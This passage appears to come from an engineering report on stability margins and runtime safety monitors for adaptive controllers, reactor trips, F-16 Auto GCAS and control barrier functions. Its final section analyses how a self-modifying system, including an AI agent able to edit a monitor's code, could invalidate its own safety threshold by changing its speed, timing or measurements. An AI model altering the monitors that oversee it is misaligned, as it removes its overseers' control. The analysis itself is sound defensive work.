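| 0.1 rad/s | −0.25 per second | −0.25 per second |
| 0.5 rad/s | −0.25 | +0.31 |
| 1.0 rad/s (the original example) | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| 1.5 rad/s | −0.25 | +0.31 |
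| 2.0 rad/s | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The system is unstable at speeds between 0.29 and 1.71 radians per second, according to Josić and Rosenbaum's formula. They also describe an example by Wu of the opposite case, in which every frozen system is unstable but all solutions decay.

Frozen analysis is valid if the coefficients change slowly enough. *The impact of high frequency-based stability on the onset of action potentials* (2024), a study of neuron models, includes a lemma that gives a speed up to which the analysis is guaranteed to be valid. The lemma uses an energy function like the one in the stability proof for adaptive control, chosen to fall at a known rate in each frozen system. Changing the coefficients also changes the energy function, but the energy still falls overall if this effect is smaller than the decay. For the Markus-Yamabe system, the lemma guarantees stability up to 0.16 radians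 per second, a little over half the true limit.

The drifting tank's gain changes slowly enough for frozen analysis during most of its drift. But to save a damaged aircraft, an adaptive controller may need to change its parameters about as fast as the aircraft moves, and then treating them as constant is not justified.

### NASA's swing and jigsaw

Hodel, Whorton and Zhu, in *Stability Metrics for Simulation and Flight-Software Assessment and Monitoring of Adaptive Control*, tested frozen-time margins on two physical examples. One is a playground swing about 3 metres long, whose rider pumps it by moving up and down, changing its effective length by up to 0.2 metres either way. With the length frozen at each of ten values, the swing was stable, with an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 10 to 14 degrees. In a simulation with the rider pumping, however, the swing's motion grew until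 it diverged.

The frozen model leaves out a term that depends on how fast the length changes, and that term drives the swing. Hodel and colleagues use their other example to show that a frozen model can be wrong about stability even when it includes such a term. A half-metre pendulum stands upright on a jigsaw-like base that vibrates through 2 centimetres, 3,000 times a minute. They included the base's acceleration in the model and froze it at ten values. Five of the resulting models were unstable, and the other five had phase margins below 0.03 degrees. In simulation, however, the vibration kept the pendulum upright and its swings died away.

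Neither example contains an adaptive controller, but the swing comes closer because the rider's movements depend on the swing's motion, much as an adaptive law responds to the tracking error. Hodel and colleagues argue that frozen-time methods have long worked in flight control largely because the systems changed slowly, and they expect more trouble as aircraft have to move quickly between operating conditions.

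### Adding delay until the loop fails

Delay margin is still meaningful in an adaptive loop, because an engineer can delay the control signal in any simulation and check whether the system remains stable. The engineer increases the delay until the loop becomes unstable and records the largest delay at which it was still stable. For most adaptive controllers, this is the only practical way to find the margin, though the L1 delay-margin theorem gives a lower bound for one family.

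Failure needs a definition because a nonlinear system may oscillate without diverging. Stepanyan and colleagues suggest setting a limit on the response, such as twice the response without added delay. They simulated a transport aircraft that had lost 26% of its left wing tip and found a delay margin of 0.199 s with an adaptation gain of 50 and 0.090 s with a gain of 200.

Chai, Medagoda and Kayacan (2021), in *Adaptive and Efficient Model Predictive Control for Booster Re-entry*, measured what adaptation cost a simulated rocket booster returning from Mach 5. Their basic controller predicts the booster's response from a model, and they added an L1 adaptive controller to correct for errors in that model. Without adaptation, the booster's frozen-time phase margins were at least 125 degrees and its gain margins infinite. The delay margins were:

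| Speed | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 5 | 300 ms | 67 ms |
| Mach 3 | 310 ms | 67 ms |
| Mach 2 | 280 ms | 64 ms |
| Mach 1 | 287 ms | 65 ms |

Adaptation cut the booster's delay margin by more than three-quarters, but the booster followed commands much better when the model was wrong. With weakened actuators and a severe model error, adaptation reduced the tracking error from 258 to 81 on the paper's scale. Over 100 simulations with random errors, the average tracking error fell only from 97 to 90, but the standard deviation fell from 29.1 to 8.0, so adaptation helped mainly in the bad cases. Whether the remaining 65 ms margin is enough depends on the delays in the real sensors, computer and actuators, which the simulations did not include.

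A simulated delay margin applies only to the conditions of the simulation. For the drifting tank with γ = 10, no command and the same sensor noise as before, the gain reaches 5 after 30 seconds, and the loop then tolerates 0.21 s of extra delay. After two minutes the gain is 14 and the loop tolerates only 0.01 s. A 30-second test would therefore give a reassuring margin for a controller that fails 107 seconds later with no added delay. The margin also depends on the size of the command and on where in the loop the engineer inserts the delay.

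Engineers can also use the delay margin as a design requirement. In *Implementation and Evaluation of Multiple Adaptive Control Technologies*, Campbell, Kaneshige and colleagues tuned seven adaptive controllers for a simulated airliner so that each could tolerate a delay of 0.05 s. They chose this figure from experience with flight-test hardware, and in most cases raised the adaptation gain as far as the requirement allowed. They knew of no generally accepted tuning method. An idealised simulation without the delay can make very high adaptation gains look unrealistically good.

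Kimbrell, Johnson and colleagues, in *A process to obtain robustness metrics for adaptive flight controllers*, convert such results into the familiar gain and phase margins. They find the adaptive controller's stability limits in randomised simulations, fit a linear controller to those limits, and use its margins as worst-case equivalents. They also describe measuring delay margins in flight tests. But a crew cannot keep pushing an aircraft towards instability during normal service, so the method gives a margin measured in advance rather than a continuous reading.

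### Bounded linear stability analysis

Bounded linear stability analysis estimates a phase margin while the controller is adapting. Nguyen and colleagues at NASA developed it by replacing the adaptive law, over a short period, with a linear approximation. The tank shows how this works. Its full update law is dk/dt = γ·x·e, where e is the tracking error. Let z = (k − k\*)·x, the part of the control signal that comes from the error in the gain. Its rate of change is

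dz/dt = γ·x²·e + (k − k\*)·dx/dt

The method replaces x² with its average over a short window, α, and treats the last term as a bounded disturbance. Apart from that disturbance, the equations are now linear:

de/dt = −2e − z, dz/dt = γα·e

Adaptation therefore acts like an integral term, which builds up the correction as long as an error lasts. The equivalent loop is L(s) = 2/s + γα/s². Its phase margin is arctan(2ω/(γα)), where ω² = 2 + √(4 + γ²α²).

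If the tank follows a steady command r, then α is about r². With γ = 10 and the gain already at its ideal value of 2, the margins are:

| Command r | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.79 s |
| 0.5 | 61° | 0.47 s |
| 1 | 35° | 0.17 s |
| 2 | 18° | 0.05 s |

The frozen gain is the same in every row, so a frozen-time analysis would give a delay margin of 0.79 s throughout. With the real delay of 0.1 s, the loop is stable at r = 1 but unstable at r = 2. Doubling the command quadruples α, and the extra integral action reduces the margin to less than 0.1 s.

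For their damaged aircraft, Nguyen and Boskovic calculated the phase margin in pitch at four adaptation gains:

| Adaptation gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | 64.1° |
| 100 | 53.3° |
| 1,000 | 24.6° |
| 10,000 | 8.1° |

The gain was limited to 212 to keep the customary 45-degree phase margin. This removed the high-frequency oscillations, but a controller that used only direct adaptation then had large initial errors.

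A fixed limit cannot follow changes in the signals. In *Adjustment of Adaptive Gain with Bounded Linear Stability Analysis*, Bakhtiari-Nejad, Nguyen and Krishnakumar therefore recalculate the gain during flight, an approach they call metrics-driven adaptive control. Every 0.65 s, the controller averages the recent inputs to its adaptive law, solves for the adaptation gain that gives a phase margin of 45 degrees, and uses that gain in the next window. A fixed gain of 1,000 gave a margin of only 21 degrees. In simulation, the aircraft tolerated a delay of 0.22 s with the adjusted gain, compared with less than 0.07 s with the fixed gain. Pitch tracking hardly changed, but roll and yaw errors increased.

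The method had predicted a delay margin of 0.16 s for the adjusted controller. The estimate was conservative, and Bakhtiari-Nejad and colleagues conclude that the method is reliable, but one aircraft flying one manoeuvre is weak evidence for that. The calculation also needs a model of the aircraft. Because the damaged aircraft's true model is unknown, they use the ideal loop that would exist if adaptation had already corrected every error. That assumption is least accurate just after the damage, when the margin matters most. Stepanyan and colleagues, including Nguyen and Krishnakumar, write that approximate methods of this kind need further theoretical justification.

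The 45-degree target comes from experience with aircraft whose controllers did not adapt, and nobody has comparable service experience to show how much estimated margin an adapting controller needs.

Still, the method can run on board. According to Campbell and colleagues, it needs stored data from a sliding window of suitable length and some extra calculation.

### The parametric safety margin

A more direct approach is to ask how far the plant can change before the controlled system violates a requirement. Matsutani, Crespo and colleagues (2010), in *An Adaptive Control Technology for Safety of a GTM-like Aircraft*, call this distance the parametric safety margin. For one uncertain parameter p with nominal value p₀, it is

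ρ = |p̃ − p₀|

where p̃ is the value closest to p₀ at which some requirement fails. They find it by simulating a manoeuvre with increasingly large changes in p. The full nonlinear aircraft and its adaptive law are both in the simulation, so nothing has to be linear or frozen.

They required that the aircraft have enough control authority to fly steadily, stay within a structural load limit, settle close to its command, and keep its total tracking error below a set value. They then compared a fixed controller with the same controller plus adaptation in nine cases, including these:

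| Change to the aircraft | Margin, fixed controller | Margin, adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Both elevators lose effectiveness | 33% | 42% |
| One aileron loses effectiveness | 14% | 20% |
| One engine loses thrust | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| One elevator jams temporarily | 1.1 s | 2.1 s |

Adaptation increased the margin in eight of the nine cases, by between 4% and 133%. In the ninth, a delay in the control signals, the margin fell by 13.9%. Chai and colleagues saw a much larger loss, but they measured the distance to instability. A parametric safety margin is the distance to the first violation of any requirement, which in most of the nine cases was poor tracking.

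The overall margin can also rise while the margin for one requirement falls. When one aileron weakened, adaptation raised the overall margin from 14% to 20% but reduced the margin for the stability requirement. An engineer who cares most about loss of control should therefore look at the margin for each requirement separately.

Varying one parameter at a time has the same weakness as testing the spinning satellite one loop at a time. Matsutani and colleagues warn that a combination of small changes may cause failure much closer to the nominal point than any single change would. They define a version for several parameters, which finds the largest box around the nominal values in which every requirement holds, but they do not use it in their nine cases.

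All of this takes many simulations and a model of each kind of damage, so engineers have to do it before flight. The result can still be useful during flight if the aircraft can measure the relevant parameter. For example, a monitor that estimates elevator effectiveness could act before the loss reaches 42%, with an allowance for estimation error and simultaneous faults.

### Comparison with a reference model

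A monitor can also compare the aircraft's response with that of a linear reference model whose margins engineers already know. Stepanyan and colleagues do this in a set of twelve metrics, which they call unified because the metrics apply to any adaptive controller. The set includes gain, phase and delay margins, as well as measures of how far the aircraft's motion and control signals depart from the ideal, how much a command in one axis disturbs the others, and the structural loads.

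These comparisons require no linear approximation of the adaptive law, and the controller can update the tracking metrics continuously. But good tracking is not evidence of a large margin. Stepanyan and colleagues repeated their simulations of the damaged aircraft with a delay of 0.07 s already in the loop:

| | Adaptation gain 50 | Adaptation gain 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining delay margin | 0.129 s | 0.020 s |
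| Largest tracking error | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Accumulated tracking error | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Largest control-signal error | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Accumulated control-signal error | 0.37 | 0.52 |

(The errors are relative to the size of the ideal signal.)

The controller with only 0.020 s of margin left had the lower accumulated tracking error, so a monitor based on that error would have rated the more dangerous setting as better. The control-signal errors did rise, but calculating them requires the ideal control signal for the damaged aircraft. The researchers could construct that signal because they had specified the damage, but in an emergency those details would not be available.

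### Which of these could carry a runtime threshold

A monitor needs a number that it can calculate during flight and that changes before control is lost. Hodel and colleagues propose one that is easy to calculate, the short-term departure index:

(1/T)·ln(size of the error now / size of the error T seconds ago)

A positive value means that the error is growing. The index requires no model of the plant and makes a reasonable last alarm, but it doesn't show how close a stable system is to diverging. In the drifting tank, the index after a disturbance would be about −2.6 per second with a gain margin of 17.9 dB and still −2.4 with a margin of only 3 dB. Hodel and colleagues note that the index can also miss an unstable mode that the current motion does not excite.

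They also propose monitoring the distance from the current error to the edge of a region from which recovery is certain. This would be closer to a true margin, but finding the region requires a Lyapunov function, the energy-like function used in the stability proof. Stepanyan and colleagues object that for an adaptive controller this function includes parameter errors that the controller does not know.

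Bounded linear stability analysis is the best candidate for estimating a margin in flight, because its estimate falls when faster adaptation or larger signals reduce the margin. But it cannot detect a change that its model leaves out. For the tank with r = 1, it gives a delay margin of 0.17 s whether the real delay is 0.1 s or 0.2 s, although the loop is unstable at 0.2 s. A monitor that also measured the delay could act as the delay approached the estimated margin. Its threshold would have to change with the command r, falling from 0.17 s at r = 1 to 0.05 s at r = 2.

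## Turning a safety limit into a runtime threshold

The tank's delay monitor had a single allowance of 0.05 s to cover both measurement error and the hand-over to the backup. When there are many sources of error, engineers need a rule for combining them, and the nuclear industry has documented one in detail.

### The error budget of a reactor trip

A reactor's protection system shuts the plant down when a measured quantity, such as pressure, crosses a value called the trip setpoint. US regulations require a setpoint that triggers the shutdown early enough to correct the problem before the plant exceeds its safety limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an acceptable method in Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), which endorses the 2018 edition of an industry standard, ISA 67.04.01.

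Engineers start from the safety limit and work back towards normal operation. The plant's safety analysis gives an analytical limit, the value by which protective action must begin. The gap between the two limits covers the response time of the equipment and errors in the accident model, but usually not the errors of the instruments. The engineers therefore subtract the total instrument error, U, from the analytical limit:

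U = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) + B

The terms e₁ to eₙ are independent random errors. They rarely all reach their largest values in the same direction at once, so their combined size is less than the sum of their individual sizes. B is the total bias, meaning errors that always push the reading the same way, and it counts in full because nothing cancels it.

The standard also requires each estimate e to bound the error with 95% probability at 95% confidence, which engineers call the 95/95 criterion. The first figure is the share of errors that the bound must cover, and the second allows for calculating the bound from a limited sample. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a two-sided bound from ten measurements has to extend about 3.4 standard deviations each way. The distance falls to 2.2 with a hundred measurements and 1.96 with unlimited data. Engineers with too little data to calculate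 a bound must choose a bounding value and document their reasons.

Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2011), which follows an earlier edition of the guide, works through a pressure channel for a small reactor:

| Source of error | Size (psi) |
|---|---|
| Environment of the sensor | 27.5 |
| Sensor drift between calibrations | 13.75 |
| Calibration tolerance | 5.5 |
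| Sensor accuracy | 2.75 |
| Digital protection system | 1.1 |
| Test equipment | 0.69 |
| Power supply | 0.55 |
| **Root of the sum of squares** | **31.4** |

The analytical limit is 1,047.0 psi and the combined error is 31.4 psi, so the highest acceptable setpoint is 1,015.6 psi. Adding the errors directly would give a combined error of 51.8 psi. The two largest errors account for almost all of the 31.4 psi, and eliminating the other five would reduce it by less than 1 psi.

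This channel has no known bias. If its sensor always read 10 psi low, the engineers would have to lower the setpoint by another 10 psi. Treating the bias as a random error would lower it by only 1.5 psi. Wrongly assuming that errors are independent also makes the margin too small. If heat caused both the environmental error and the drift, the engineers would have to add those two directly before combining them with the rest, which would raise the total to 41.7 psi.

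The same question arises with a single instrument over time. The NRC gives the example of a pressure transmitter that may drift by 0.25% of its range in six months but goes 24 months between calibrations. The four six-month drifts add up to 1% if they are all in the same direction, but combine to 0.5% if they are independent. The NRC and the industry have discussed which calculation to use, and the answer depends on whether an instrument that has drifted upwards tends to keep drifting upwards.

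Babcock & Wilcox then lower the setpoint by another 55 psi, to 960.6. This margin is larger than the whole calculated error and rests on engineering judgement. They justify it by citing rounding errors and the need to avoid spurious trips. The second reason is wrong for a trip on rising pressure, because a lower setpoint is closer to normal operation and makes spurious trips more likely.

Technicians check the budget during service by comparing the setpoint they find at each calibration with the one they left at the previous calibration. In this example, a shift of more than 15.1 psi suggests that the instrument is no longer behaving as assumed in the calculation. The NRC expects the plant to evaluate such a channel immediately, before returning it to service.

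### Monitor and backup

A reactor trip always triggers the same action, and the analytical limit allows for the time that action takes. For a vehicle, whether a backup controller can keep it safe depends on its position and speed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general arrangement. A primary controller, which may be a pilot, a neural network or an adaptive controller, issues commands. A monitor checks whether the system would stay safe, and if not, a backup controller takes over or modifies the commands. The version that only switches from one controller to the other is called the Simplex architecture. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, covers using runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of functions too complex to verify in the usual way.

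The monitor must check whether the system can stay within its limits, as well as whether it is within them now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. They define the safe set as the states from which a given controller can keep the system within its limits for all future time. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup controller while the system is still in that controller's safe set.

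Engineers can check this during operation in two ways. They can calculate the boundary of the safe set in advance and store it as a formula, which is quick to evaluate but hard to derive for a complicated vehicle. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state many times a second and act when the simulated manoeuvre barely succeeds. Each simulation can stop once the vehicle reaches a condition known to be safe, such as standing still or circling at a constant height. Longer simulations are more sensitive to sensor noise, and a simulation that checks only certain instants could miss a violation between them.

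Engineers must also decide when to hand control back. A latched monitor keeps the backup active until a specified release condition holds, while an unlatched one returns control as soon as the system is back in the safe set.

This arrangement suits controllers that change, because the safety argument depends only on the monitor, the backup and the model of the plant. Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the primary controller. It is harder to say whether this holds when the system changes itself. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller, and they warn that the guarantee is invalid if the real system departs significantly from the model.

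### A vehicle closing on an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle is approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s and its backup controller brakes at 6 m/s². The monitor's threshold is a distance with three parts:

- Braking takes v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the deceleration: 20²/12 = 33.3 m.
- The monitor and brakes take 0.3 s to react, during which the vehicle covers 20 × 0.3 = 6 m.
- The distance sensor may read 1 m too high.

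The monitor must therefore act when the measured distance is 40.3 m. If it waited until the true distance was 30 m, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at 10.6 m/s.

The figure of 40.3 m belongs to one speed. At 10 m/s the same formula gives 12.3 m, and at 30 m/s it gives 85 m, so the monitor has to recalculate the threshold as the speed changes. It also depends on every assumption in the sum:

| Changed assumption | Distance at which the monitor must act |
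|---|---|
| None | 40.3 m |
| The monitor checks the distance only every 0.1 s | 42.3 m |
| The primary controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the reaction time | 43.5 m |
| The true speed is 21 m/s | 44.1 m |
| The reaction takes 0.5 s | 44.3 m |
| The road is wet and the brakes give only 4 m/s² | 57.0 m |

The third row is easy to overlook because the original calculation treats the vehicle's speed as constant until the brakes work. A threshold that has to protect against any primary controller must be set for the worst action the controller could take in those 0.3 s.

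The reactor engineers' rule shows how to combine such errors. Suppose the braking can be 10% weaker than expected, the reaction 0.1 s slower, the speed 2% higher and the distance 1 m shorter. Separately, these errors add 3.7, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 m to the nominal 39.3 m. If they are random and independent, the square root of the sum of their squares is 4.6 m, so the monitor must act at 43.9 m. Adding the errors directly would raise that threshold to 47.5 m. The extra acceleration by the primary controller should be added in full, like a bias, because a faulty controller might accelerate the same way every time.

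A larger distance is safer but triggers the monitor when nothing is wrong. A driver who brakes smoothly at 4 m/s² from 51 m away, to stop 1 m short of the obstacle, is in no danger and starts well outside the threshold. But as the vehicle slows, the allowances for reaction time and sensor error shrink more slowly than the braking distance. At 7.2 m/s, 7.5 m from the obstacle, the monitor would take over with full braking. Drivers who experienced this every day would want to switch the monitor off.

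### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has had a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It is meant to stop undamaged aircraft from flying into the ground when the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes cause 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

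The system uses the aircraft's position, its known performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether a collision is imminent, rather than relying on a fixed minimum altitude. If one is, then at the last moment when the maneuver will still work, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

A short calculation shows what sets the last moment. In the simplified aircraft model that Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use for an F-16, an aircraft with its wings level and its speed constant changes its dive angle γ at a rate of g(n − cos γ)/V. Here V is the speed and n is the load factor, the number of g that the pilot feels. Adding up the height lost until the aircraft is level gives

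Δh = (V²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

At 400 knots, or 206 m/s, the results are:

| Dive angle | Height lost in a 5 g pull | Height lost in a 4 g pull | Height lost by waiting 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 142 m | 189 m | 154 m |
| 45° | 305 m | 402 m | 218 m |
| 60° | 508 m | 665 m | 267 m |

(Rolling the wings level first takes additional height.)

A margin of several hundred metres could cover errors in the map, the navigation and the strength of the pull-up, but it could also trigger unwanted recoveries when fighter pilots dive at the ground or fly low on purpose. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes unnecessary, untimely and interruptive activations as nuisances, which disrupt the pilot's work and reduce trust in the system. Hobbs and colleagues give the nuisance limit for Auto GCAS as 1.5 s of "time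 available", the time left before a recovery would have to begin.

This limits how large the margin can be. In a 45-degree dive, 1.5 s corresponds to 218 m of height. An aircraft that achieved only 4 g would use 97 m of that, leaving about 120 m for all other errors. Engineers who need more margin have to reduce the errors, for example with a better terrain map, because they cannot move the threshold any earlier.

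The 5 g pull is part of the same compromise. A gentler recovery would have to start sooner, and pilots may find it unnecessary because they could have pulled harder and later themselves. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) accordingly describes the operational requirements as both aggressive and timely.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot in Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor told him three times over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS acted at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

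In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The count may be several years old, because Lockheed Martin's own page gives the same totals next to plans for 2019 and 2020 that it still describes as future. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 deaths. This figure describes capability, and confirming it would require the number of crashes and failed recoveries on equipped aircraft as well as the number of saves.

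Many F-16s still lack the system. Taiwan lost one during a night mission on 6 January 2026, after the pilot reported a computer malfunction that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so installing the system requires new wiring, structural work and a special flight computer. It is unclear whether Auto GCAS would have saved this aircraft, because the system also depends on good navigation data.

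### Control barrier functions

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in full control until it takes over completely. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. At each instant, the controller may choose only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h is large, and the condition permits h to fall quickly. Close to the boundary h may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. A system that starts with h above zero and always obeys the inequality therefore never leaves the safe set. A safety filter applies this by choosing, from the permitted commands, the one closest to what the primary controller asked for.

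For the vehicle, ignoring reaction time and sensor error, the natural choice is the distance d to the obstacle minus the braking distance:

h = d − v²/(2b), with b = 6 m/s²

The distance d falls at a rate of v. If the vehicle brakes with deceleration u, then dh/dt = −v + v·u/b, and the inequality becomes

u ≥ b·(1 − α·h/v)

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, this requires:

| Distance to the obstacle | h | What the filter requires |
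|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | Acceleration of no more than 2 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | No acceleration |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | Braking at 3 m/s² or more |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | Braking at 6 m/s² |

The designers can choose α, and a larger value makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. For any α, every state in the safe set must have at least one available command that satisfies the inequality. The vehicle's brakes are just strong enough for this, because the inequality never requires more than 6 m/s² of deceleration. Finding a function with this property is difficult for an aircraft with limited controls.

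Singletary and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting the computer simulate a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. Their h is the smallest clearance from any limit during the simulated turn, including a check that the turn finishes. They then blend the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command, with λ = e^(−β·h)

λ is almost zero far from the limits, where the pilot flies normally, and 1 at the boundary, where the backup has full control. The constant β sets how close to the boundary the blending begins.

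Researchers tested the Guardrails system in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. They knew of no earlier flight of a controller based on barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. The tests set limits on altitude, load factor and position, and the pilots tried to break them. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between the two. Guardrails completed all 14 test points.

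With the load factor limited to between 0.2 and 4 g, the measured value went past the limits by fractions of a g, although Singletary and colleagues conclude that Guardrails kept every limit. In the design model, the load factor follows the command with a simple lag and never overshoots, so keeping the command within the limits should have been enough. The real aircraft does overshoot, and although the excess was harmless in these tests, the same kind of unmodelled behaviour undermines stability margins. If the overshoot never exceeded 0.3 g, for example, limiting the command to 3.7 g would have kept the aircraft within the 4 g limit.

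### An extra term for model error

Engineers can build such an allowance into the inequality. Suppose that something missing from the vehicle's model, such as a slope, changes its deceleration by an unknown amount w, so that dv/dt = −u + w. The engineers know only that w is no larger than W. The inequality has to hold for the worst case, which changes it to

u ≥ b·(1 − α·h/v) + W

The filter adds W because w is unknown. If W is 1 m/s² and b is still 6, the filter would require 7 m/s² at the boundary, which the brakes cannot deliver. The designers therefore have to keep some braking in reserve and calculate the safe set with b = 5. This moves the boundary at 20 m/s out from 33.3 m to 40 m. A robust barrier function requires only a bound on w, but the vehicle loses 6.7 m of usable road even when the model is exact.

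An adaptive version measures w and reduces the allowance. Each time the vehicle changes speed, the monitor can compare the actual deceleration with the commanded one. If this comparison is accurate to 0.3 m/s² and gives 0.2, then w must lie between −0.1 and 0.5. Each new reading gives another interval, and the true value has to be in all of them. The designers can then set b to 6 minus the largest w still possible:

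| What the monitor knows about w (m/s²) | Reliable braking b | Braking distance | Threshold with 7 m for reaction and sensor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | 5.0 m/s² | 40.0 m | 47.0 m |
| Between −0.1 and 0.5, after one reading | 5.5 m/s² | 36.4 m | 43.4 m |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3, after several readings | 5.7 m/s² | 35.1 m | 42.1 m |

As the interval narrows, b increases and so does h, which enlarges the safe set. A vehicle that was safe before the update is still safe after it.

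When setting the allowance, the interval around an estimate matters more than the estimate itself. Good tracking alone doesn't justify a smaller allowance, because the monitor needs a proven bound on the remaining error. A smaller allowance could also help in ground collision avoidance by letting the system wait longer before it takes over. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* applies adaptive barrier functions to that problem.

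The measurements also have to come from the conditions where the safety limit matters, which is the problem of persistent excitation again. For example, readings taken during gentle braking are little use for predicting how much brakes will fade when hot.

The method also assumes that w stays constant. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that grippers wear and calibration drifts while a robot practises, so its model error can change even if its surroundings do not. Suppose the vehicle has narrowed w to between 0.1 and 0.3 on a nearly level road and then starts down a 10% slope, which raises w to about 1. The original threshold of 47 m allowed for this, but with the new threshold of 42.1 m, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at 7 m/s if the reaction time and sensor error were at their full values. Designers can prevent this by letting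 the interval for w widen again between readings at the fastest rate w could change, but they then have to estimate that rate.

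## Whether a fixed threshold still holds after the system modifies itself

The 40.3 m threshold for the braking vehicle assumes a speed of 20 m/s. Suppose the vehicle's controller learns to finish its trips sooner and now approaches obstacles at 25 m/s. The monitor then has to act at 25²/12 + 0.3 × 25 + 1 = 60.6 m. If it still waits for a reading of 40.3 m, the vehicle can hit the obstacle at 15.6 m/s, even though the monitor and the brakes work as designed.

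A monitor that stores the formula v²/12 + 0.3v + 1 and applies it to the measured speed still stops the vehicle in time. The formula is as fixed as the number, but the threshold it gives changes with speed.

### When a fixed number survives

A fixed threshold remains valid after a self-modification if it meets these conditions:

- The limit belongs to the plant and does not depend on the controller.
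- The measurement, the monitor and the backup controller lie outside what the system can change.
- The worst case that the engineers assumed still covers everything the modified system can do.

A wing's breaking load meets the first condition, because it is the same under any controller. The tank's delay limit, π/(2k), does not, because it falls as the gain k rises. Engineers can keep a fixed threshold valid in such cases by restricting the modification, for example with a projection that caps k.

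The vehicle's limit does belong to the plant, but a self-modification can still break the other two conditions:

| What changes | Distance needed | Fixed 40.3 m | Formula in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route, with the speed still at most 20 m/s | 40.3 m | Holds | Holds |
| The speed rises to 25 m/s | 60.6 m | Fails | Holds |
| At 25 m/s, the controller also accelerates at 3 m/s² during the reaction time | 64.5 m | Fails | Fails |
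| At 25 m/s, extra computation slows the reaction to 0.5 s | 65.6 m | Fails | Fails |
| At 25 m/s, a recalibrated speed signal reads 20 m/s | 60.6 m | Fails | Fails |

Engineers can add an allowance for the engine's maximum acceleration, which is a property of the plant, and can prevent the slower reaction by running the monitor on its own computer. No formula protects against the false speed signal, because the system has changed the measurement itself.

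A fixed threshold can also remain safe as speed changes if the engineers set it for the highest speed. If a mechanical limiter caps the vehicle at 30 m/s, a threshold of 85 m is enough at every speed, but at 10 m/s the monitor would intervene more than 70 m too early.

A threshold formula can account for changes in a parameter's value but miss a change in the controller's structure. For the tank, the monitor could act whenever the delay comes within 0.05 s of π/(2k). As k rises from 7.85 to 11.1, this correctly lowers the threshold from 0.15 s to 0.09 s. But if the system leaves k at 7.85 and adds an integral term with a gain of 30, which removes the standing error, the loop becomes unstable at a delay of 0.134 s, while the formula still puts the threshold at 0.15 s.

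Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes between changing a rule, changing the mechanism that modifies rules, and changing the criterion that decides which modifications to keep. In the tank example, raising k changes a rule, rewriting the adaptive law changes a mechanism, and moving the threshold changes a criterion. Koch also asks analysts to state where the system's boundary lies before they call anything a self-modification. Stating the boundary also helps with safety monitors, because a monitor whose code sits in a repository that an AI agent can edit is inside the boundary, even if a diagram shows it as separate.

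### Rechecking the guard with each update

A runtime guard can make one version of a robot's controller safer, but Luo and colleagues argue that the updating process is safe only if accepting an update includes rechecking the guard's assumptions. A new controller may exceed the speeds or delays the guard allows for, and a revised reset routine may leave the robot in a position it cannot recover from.

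Even a change of scale can alter what a fixed threshold allows. Many robot controllers issue commands as fractions of a reference value taken from their training data. If retraining raises that value from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s, a guard that caps commands at 0.9 of it will allow 0.72 m/s instead of 0.45 m/s, even though the guard and its threshold are unchanged.

Luo and colleagues recommend recording which versions of the other components each safeguard was tested with, and treating the test as out of date when any of them changes. They inferred this recommendation from failures in the robot studies they reviewed. Nobody has yet tested the practice over several generations of a robot that revises its own learning procedure.

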